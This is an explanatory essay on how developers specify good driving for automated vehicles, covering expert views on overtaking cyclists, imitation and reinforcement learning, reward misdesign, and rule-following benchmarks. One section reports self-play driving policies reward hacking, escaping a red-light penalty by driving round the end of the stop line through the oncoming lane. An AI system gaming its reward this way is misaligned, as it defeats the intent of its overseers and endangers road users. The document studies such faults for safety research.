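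The objection is therefore right about design but weaker as a criticism of the standard itself. Under a standard, an investigator can ask whether 17 mph was too fast even though the vehicle did not exceed any posted limit at the point of impact. Under a list of rules, an investigator could ask this only if the list's writers had thought of it. The developer still needs the list, and other people can use the standard to criticise what is on it.

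The standard leaves open whether a vehicle may use its faster reactions to justify driving faster. In the Santa Monica table, a vehicle that responds in 0.3 seconds can stop in time at 15 mph, while a person can do so at 12 mph. If regulators compare outcomes, the vehicle may drive at 15 mph, but if they compare behaviour, it should slow down as a careful person would, and its faster reactions would give pedestrians extra safety. The British draft uses behaviour to assess vehicles before authorisation and outcomes to monitor the fleet afterwards, so developers could face both comparisons.

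### Experts on overtaking a cyclist

Good driving does not seem to have one obvious meaning that specialists agree on in everyday situations. Suryana and colleagues interviewed 18 experts, 12 from universities and six from industry, about what an automated vehicle should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. Their work builds on the tracking condition of meaningful human control, under which a vehicle's behaviour should respond to people's reasons. They sorted the experts' reasons into 13 categories, including safety, compliance with the law, fairness, efficiency, comfort and local customs.

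The experts then watched a video of an automated vehicle behind a cyclist on a road with a double yellow line, which prohibits crossing. The cyclist was travelling at half the vehicle's speed. The opposite lane was empty, but no safe passing zone was visible, and the passenger needed to reach an important meeting on time. The interviewers asked what would happen next and why.

| Answer | Main reasons |
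|---|---|
| The vehicle will stay behind | Its programming follows the law, and overtaking may be dangerous |
| The vehicle or its driver will overtake | The passenger is in a hurry, and the opposite lane is empty |
| The vehicle should stay behind | Developers should program vehicles to follow the law |
| The vehicle should overtake | Staying behind may disrupt traffic, stress the cyclist and frustrate people |

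The only expert who explicitly said that the vehicle *should* stay behind was also the only participant who specialised in the legal aspects of automated vehicles. Several others thought it should cross the line. Experts used safety to support both choices. One considered overtaking risky, while another thought that holding up traffic would create more danger. Suryana and colleagues conclude that the experts treated safety as non-negotiable, but expected compliance with the law only where it did not defeat other important aims.

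Five experts described a human driver taking over to pass the cyclist. This works for a vehicle with a driver's seat and someone in it, but an empty robotaxi has to follow its specification. Other differences came from assumptions about the law. One expert expected the vehicle to overtake because British law allows drivers to pass a cyclist travelling below 10 mph.

The study is more useful for understanding experts' reasons than for measuring how much they agree. The team recruited experts through its own contacts and their referrals, and the main question asked what road users *will* do, so views on what the vehicle should do came only from experts who volunteered them. Mentioning the passenger's meeting may also have made efficiency seem more important than it would on an ordinary trip.

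Even so, the answers reveal a problem with the British draft, which does not rank its ten principles. The first is to follow traffic law and the Highway Code, while others concern proactive responses to hazards and safe interaction with cyclists. The draft therefore gives developers no general rule for cases where obeying a road marking seems to make things worse for a cyclist.

Suryana and colleagues propose that vehicles should put safety first and depart from a rule only within limits and for a good reason. A developer would have to turn this into a condition that the vehicle can check. Suppose the vehicle travels at 10 m/s and overtakes the cyclist, who travels at 5 m/s, starting 10 metres behind and finishing 10 metres ahead. This takes four seconds and 40 metres. An oncoming car at 15 m/s would cover 60 metres in that time, so the vehicle needs at least 100 metres of clear road before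 it pulls out. In the video, the opposite lane was empty at that moment, but the description does not give the distance the vehicle could see.

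## Behaviour learned from demonstrations and rewards

Developers can record many people overtaking cyclists and train software to drive similarly, instead of writing a condition for overtaking. They can also train the software in a simulator by scoring how it drives. Both methods produce a *policy*, a function that takes the current scene and returns what the car should do next. Much of what the developers want from the policy is then in the data or the scoring formula, and they may never put it into words.

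### Where developers state what they want

In *imitation learning*, the policy learns to copy recorded drives. *CorrectionPlanner* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) divides drives into half-second pieces and sorts these into 1,024 standard movements. Its policy gives each possible movement a probability, and training raises the probability of the movement the human driver made. Formally, training minimises the sum of −log π(*a* | *s*) over the recordings, with no explicit term for pedestrians, red lights or the law. Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded movement *a* in scene *s*.

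In *reinforcement learning*, software tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a number called a *reward* after each step or at the end of a drive. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. The reward is therefore a written specification, and any outcome it does not measure has no effect on training.

A more recent method takes a large model with general knowledge from text and images and adapts it to driving. Vanhoucke's slides *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* describe EMMA, a research model that Waymo built on Google's Gemini. EMMA takes camera images, the car's past motion and a route command such as "turn left", and returns the points the car should drive through next. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, EMMA was a prototype with poor spatial reasoning and high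 computing costs.

| Method | What developers state | What they leave implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Which drives to copy and how to measure the difference | Why the drivers acted as they did, and which actions were mistakes |
| Reinforcement learning | The reward and the simulator | The acceptable level of risk, and every outcome the reward omits |
| Large pretrained model | The route command and the examples used to adapt the model | Which parts of its general knowledge should affect its driving |

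Developers often combine these methods. Guo and colleagues train their policy by imitation first and then improve it with a reward.

### The price of a risky pass

That reward has only two terms. A drive without a collision is scored on its progress relative to a recorded human driver, up to a maximum of 1. A drive with a collision scores −1.

Suppose a car comes up behind a stopped delivery van. If it waits for a gap in the oncoming traffic, it safely covers 90% of the distance the human covered and scores 0.9. If it passes at once, it scores 1 unless it crashes, which happens with probability *p*. The expected score for passing is:

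(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−1) = 1 − 2*p*

Passing scores higher than waiting whenever the chance of a crash, *p*, is below 5%, because 1 − 2*p* is then more than 0.9.

| Progress if the car waits | Passing scores higher if the chance of a crash is below |
|---|---|
| 0 (the car never moves) | 50% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 0.5% |

A person who took a 5% crash risk twice a day would crash about every ten days, which hardly anyone would accept. Developers could find a more reasonable limit by expressing time and harm in money, as Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They cite the US Department of Transportation's 2020 value of $11.6 million for preventing one expected death.

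The other figures here are invented. Suppose passing saves 30 seconds, worth 25 cents at $30 an hour. A crash causes $20,000 of damage and injury and has a one in 1,000 chance of killing someone, which adds $11,600 to its expected cost. Passing is then worthwhile only if the chance of a crash is below about one in 126,000. Under the reward, the limit is more than 6,000 times as high. The penalty for a collision would have to be about 12,600 instead of 1 to bring that limit down to one in 126,000.

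This does not mean that the planner crashes in 5% of its passes, because the reward favours such a risk only when the safer choice would mean less progress. Other parts of the training also affect the driving, so someone who read only the reward would misjudge how the car drives. One part penalises the policy for departing too far from what it learned by imitation. A separate *collision critic* predicts whether a proposed movement will soon lead to a crash, and if so the planner proposes another. Guo and colleagues report that, on recorded Waymo scenes, their planner had over 20% fewer collisions than other learned planners.

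### Rewards that favoured crashing

Knox and colleagues developed eight checks for faults in rewards and applied them to 19 research papers published between 2017 and 2020. For nine of the rewards, they could compare a car that stays parked with one that crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher score.

They also calculated how often a car could crash before its expected score fell below that of a parked car. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as that estimate before parking scored better. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real safety standards do not apply.

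Guo and colleagues' reward would pass the first test, because a parked car scores 0 and a crash scores −1. It would do badly on the second, because it allows one crash for every successful trip.

Low crash penalties have a practical purpose, because a policy early in training crashes often and a severe penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that developers can instead start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or raise the penalty gradually to its proper value.

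At least 13 of the 19 papers also used *reward shaping*, which means rewarding not only good outcomes but also particular ways of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. Shaping can speed up learning, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. All eight teams that explained how they chose their reward adjusted it by trial and error until they were satisfied with the driving. A reward chosen this way may work only in the situations the team happened to watch.

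Reward shaping is still common. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists rewards for keeping a time gap to the car ahead and penalties for jerky steering and being in the wrong lane.

### Going round a red light

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies without human driving data. They used *self-play*, in which copies of one policy drive all the moving vehicles in a simulator. They eventually want to use the policies on a real car in Tartu, Estonia.

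The simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalises cars that cross it. In about 16% of 110 red-light violations inspected in a standard test, the car had avoided the penalty by using the oncoming lane to go round the end of the line. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. The developers wanted the car to stay out of the junction on red, but the penalty applied only to crossing the line.

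Most of the other violations came from a mismatch between the test's specification and the training simulator's. The test counted a violation if the light turned red before the car was fully inside the junction, even if the car had already crossed the line. The simulator did not penalise this.

Sisask and colleagues trained cars without rewarding them for obeying priority signs. In 63 scenarios with a main road and a side road, the cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them. When the team hid the lines that mark who must give way, the outcome changed in only one scenario. The cars had learned to avoid each other without using the priority rule. This can work when every car runs the same policy, but a human driver on the main road would expect the car on the side road to wait.

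These models are about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system. Gigaflow ran very few red lights in the same test, although its reward was apparently similar. A policy therefore will not necessarily exploit a loophole in its reward.

### What TrafficSignBench measures

*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) tests how well planning software follows the rules behind 34 traffic signs. It places the signs on real street layouts from Moscow and includes 29 types of scenario, with a program to detect violations of each rule. Many scenarios offer the planner an advantage for breaking the rule, such as a shortest route that runs through a no-entry street.

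A run counts as a success only if the car both obeys the sign and reaches its destination. The overall score is the average success rate across the 29 types. Eight standard planners scored between 2.9% and 9.0%. The next table compares the best result by any of them with that of a planner trained on the rules.

| Scenarios | Best standard planner | Planner trained on the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Priority, such as crossings and roundabouts | 18.6% | 57.2% |
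| Speed limits | 34.6% | 96.2% |
| Obstacles and reserved lanes | 3.7% | 90.8% |
| Routing, such as no-entry and one-way streets | 1.1% | 58.4% |
| All 29 types | 9.0% | 72.3% |

The low scores are less surprising given that the standard planners had no explicit access to the rules. The scores also count failures to arrive, so they are not compliance rates. But they still show that ordinary measures of driving can miss illegal behaviour. CaRL, which learned from a reward for completing routes, had the best conventional driving score among the standard planners and the worst score on TrafficSignBench.

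To train the better planner, Smirnova and colleagues first added hand-written rules to existing planners, such as braking hard before a stop line. They ran these planners through the training scenarios and kept the best of the successful drives. They then gave information about the signs to PlanT-2, an imitation planner, and trained it to copy those drives. Its score rose from 5.9% to 72.3%. Imitation succeeded here, but it relied on demonstrations that explicit rules had helped to produce.

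The retrained planner obeyed the sign in 96.6% of runs. In about a quarter of all runs, it obeyed but did not reach its destination. Smirnova and colleagues attributed this mainly to trouble driving the route rather than recognising the rule. With one sign, for example, the planner always complied but had collisions in 37.5% of runs and left the road in 28.5%. Giving way remained the hardest rule to follow, with compliance of about 81% at pedestrian crossings and roundabouts. The planner was evidently using the signs, because compliance fell from 90.3% to 28.9% when the team removed the signs' identity from its input in a sample of 580 runs.

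These percentages do not estimate how a robotaxi would perform on the road. The simulator gave the planner the signs directly, so the test leaves out recognition errors. Each scenario focuses on one rule, whereas a real junction may involve several, and difficult situations are much more common in the test than in normal traffic. Smirnova and colleagues also tested research planners, without the extra checks and remote assistants that a commercial service may have.

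### Safety checks around a learned driver

*End-to-end* training adjusts all parts of a system together, from sensor input to planned path, instead of training each part for its own task. A *pure* end-to-end system also converts raw sensor data directly into driving commands, without an intermediate description of the scene that other software can check.

Waymo trains its model end to end but rejects a purely end-to-end design. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the model also produces a structured description of objects and roads, which a separate layer in the car uses to check each proposed path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer, which itself uses AI, checks paths against physical limits and traffic law. A slower vision-language model helps with unusual scenes, such as a police officer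 directing traffic by hand.

In Nvidia's arrangement for its Alpamayo models, conventional software and a learned reasoning model each propose a path, and an arbitration layer chooses between them, according to Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored report on a Japanese industry summit. The largest Alpamayo model has 34 billion parameters, which developers compress to about two billion for use in a car. The ride-hailing company Bolt has chosen Alpamayo for at least 25,000 robotaxis in Europe, starting with data collection in Madrid in 2027, as Lambert (2026) reports in *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software*.

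The British company Wayve relies more heavily on learning. Its model produces a map of safe and unsafe areas and finds paths through it. In TimesLIVE's *The startup teaching cars to drive like humans, not computers* (2026), Wayve's vice-president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, argues that hand-written safety logic "becomes brittle" in unusual situations, while human drivers stay safe by becoming more cautious. Lambert's *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars* (2026) reports that Mercedes-Benz plans to put Wayve's software into cars within two years. Nissan, another customer, was still assessing its approach to safety in July 2026.

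In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai responds that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that a car cannot reload and try again as a chatbot user can. Both companies are defending their own products. Waymo has the stronger safety record, but this record covers its whole system, so it cannot show how much the separate layer contributes.

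A layer that checks a path against traffic law also works only if someone has specified the relevant law and the layer has the right facts about the scene. Waymo's checking layer did not prevent the Austin school bus incident of 12 January 2026, a month after the company described the layer, and it may have relied on the remote assistant's wrong answer.

Waymo uses another model, the *Critic*, to find poor driving in simulations and on the road. Engineers can then train the driving model on better alternatives. Waymo warns that without a good Critic, the driving model could end up evaluating itself. But the driving model, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same foundation model, so all three could fail to account for the same situations. Poddey and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which testers share the developers' simplified picture of the street.

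### Can a policy learn unwritten norms?

Learning is attractive mainly because people follow many norms they would struggle to write down. *Learning Soft Driving Constraints from Vectorized Scene Embeddings while Imitating Expert Trajectories* (2024) argues that keeping an appropriate distance, for example, is intuitive for drivers but hard to encode, so software should learn it from their behaviour.

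A driving policy can learn some norms without explicit instruction. Sisask and colleagues' policy changed lanes in time in all but one of 128 tests where the car started in the wrong lane for a turn. It also gave way to 85% of pedestrians who were already crossing, usually by passing behind them. But it stopped for only 39% of those waiting at the kerb, although many people would expect a considerate driver to stop for them too.

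Recordings of human drivers contain more of these norms, but they also contain violations. If 10% of drivers in identical scenes roll through a stop sign, the policy that minimises the imitation formula also rolls through 10% of the time. In the German motorway recordings, only 37% of vehicles satisfied every rule that Maierhofer and colleagues tested, so a policy that copied them faithfully would also break some of those rules.

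Developers can try to filter out bad examples. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025), a paper on robot learning, describes a method that copies people's consistent actions and ignores those that vary a lot. This would help with random mistakes, but it would keep a violation that nearly everyone commits, such as driving slightly above the speed limit. Waymo now has far more data from its own driverless vehicles than from human drivers. Using this data makes Waymo less dependent on human habits, but the Critic then has to catch bad behaviour in the software's own driving.

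Regulators have received complaints about the kinds of violation that copying demonstrations could produce. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's supervised driving system, which a human must monitor, after 58 reports of violations that included running red lights and changing into lanes for oncoming traffic (Xinhua, *美国将调查近290万辆"完全自动驾驶"特斯拉汽车*, 2025). A year later, the agency was reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones (Lambert, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, 2026). The cause is unclear because, although Tesla uses an end-to-end model, errors in perception or in a map could cause the same behaviour.

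Copying also fails when the policy learns the wrong reason for an action. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025) notes that a policy may pick up cues that accompany good driving without causing it. For instance, it might set off when the neighbouring car does, instead of when the light turns green. In other cases, the reason is missing from the car's data. A driver may slow down after seeing a pedestrian's face, which the car's sensors may not capture well enough. *IGDrivSim* (2024) found that simulated cars struggled to learn good behaviour from human demonstrations alone when they perceived the scene differently from the people they were copying.

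Learning from recordings also works poorly for unusual situations because recordings contain so few of them. If a police officer directed traffic at one in 100,000 junction crossings (an invented figure), a million recorded crossings would include only about ten examples, and a policy could get all ten wrong with almost no effect on its average error. Developers can give such examples more weight, as Smirnova and colleagues did for moments when a sign mattered, but they first have to decide which situations matter.

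Simulation can supply more examples. Ars Technica's *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars* (2026) reports that Waymo uses a model based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to create scenes such as snow on the Golden Gate Bridge. A reward, a human demonstration or a critic still has to supply the right response to each scene. A simulator will also include a police officer waving at the next lane only if a person or a program specifies one.

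Finally, developers need a way to tell whether the policy has learned the norm. They could learn a reward from human choices, but Knox and colleagues see no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing what people want. A rulebook could provide an explicit criterion because it can score any drive, whatever software produced it, but someone has to define each violation first.

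It can be difficult to judge whether a car has followed even a familiar rule. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general algorithm for deciding whether a car gave way at a line, so they assessed its behaviour by hand. They suggest that the policy could instead learn to give way from human drivers. This might well improve the driving, but they would still have to assess the results by hand or define giving way to find out whether it had.
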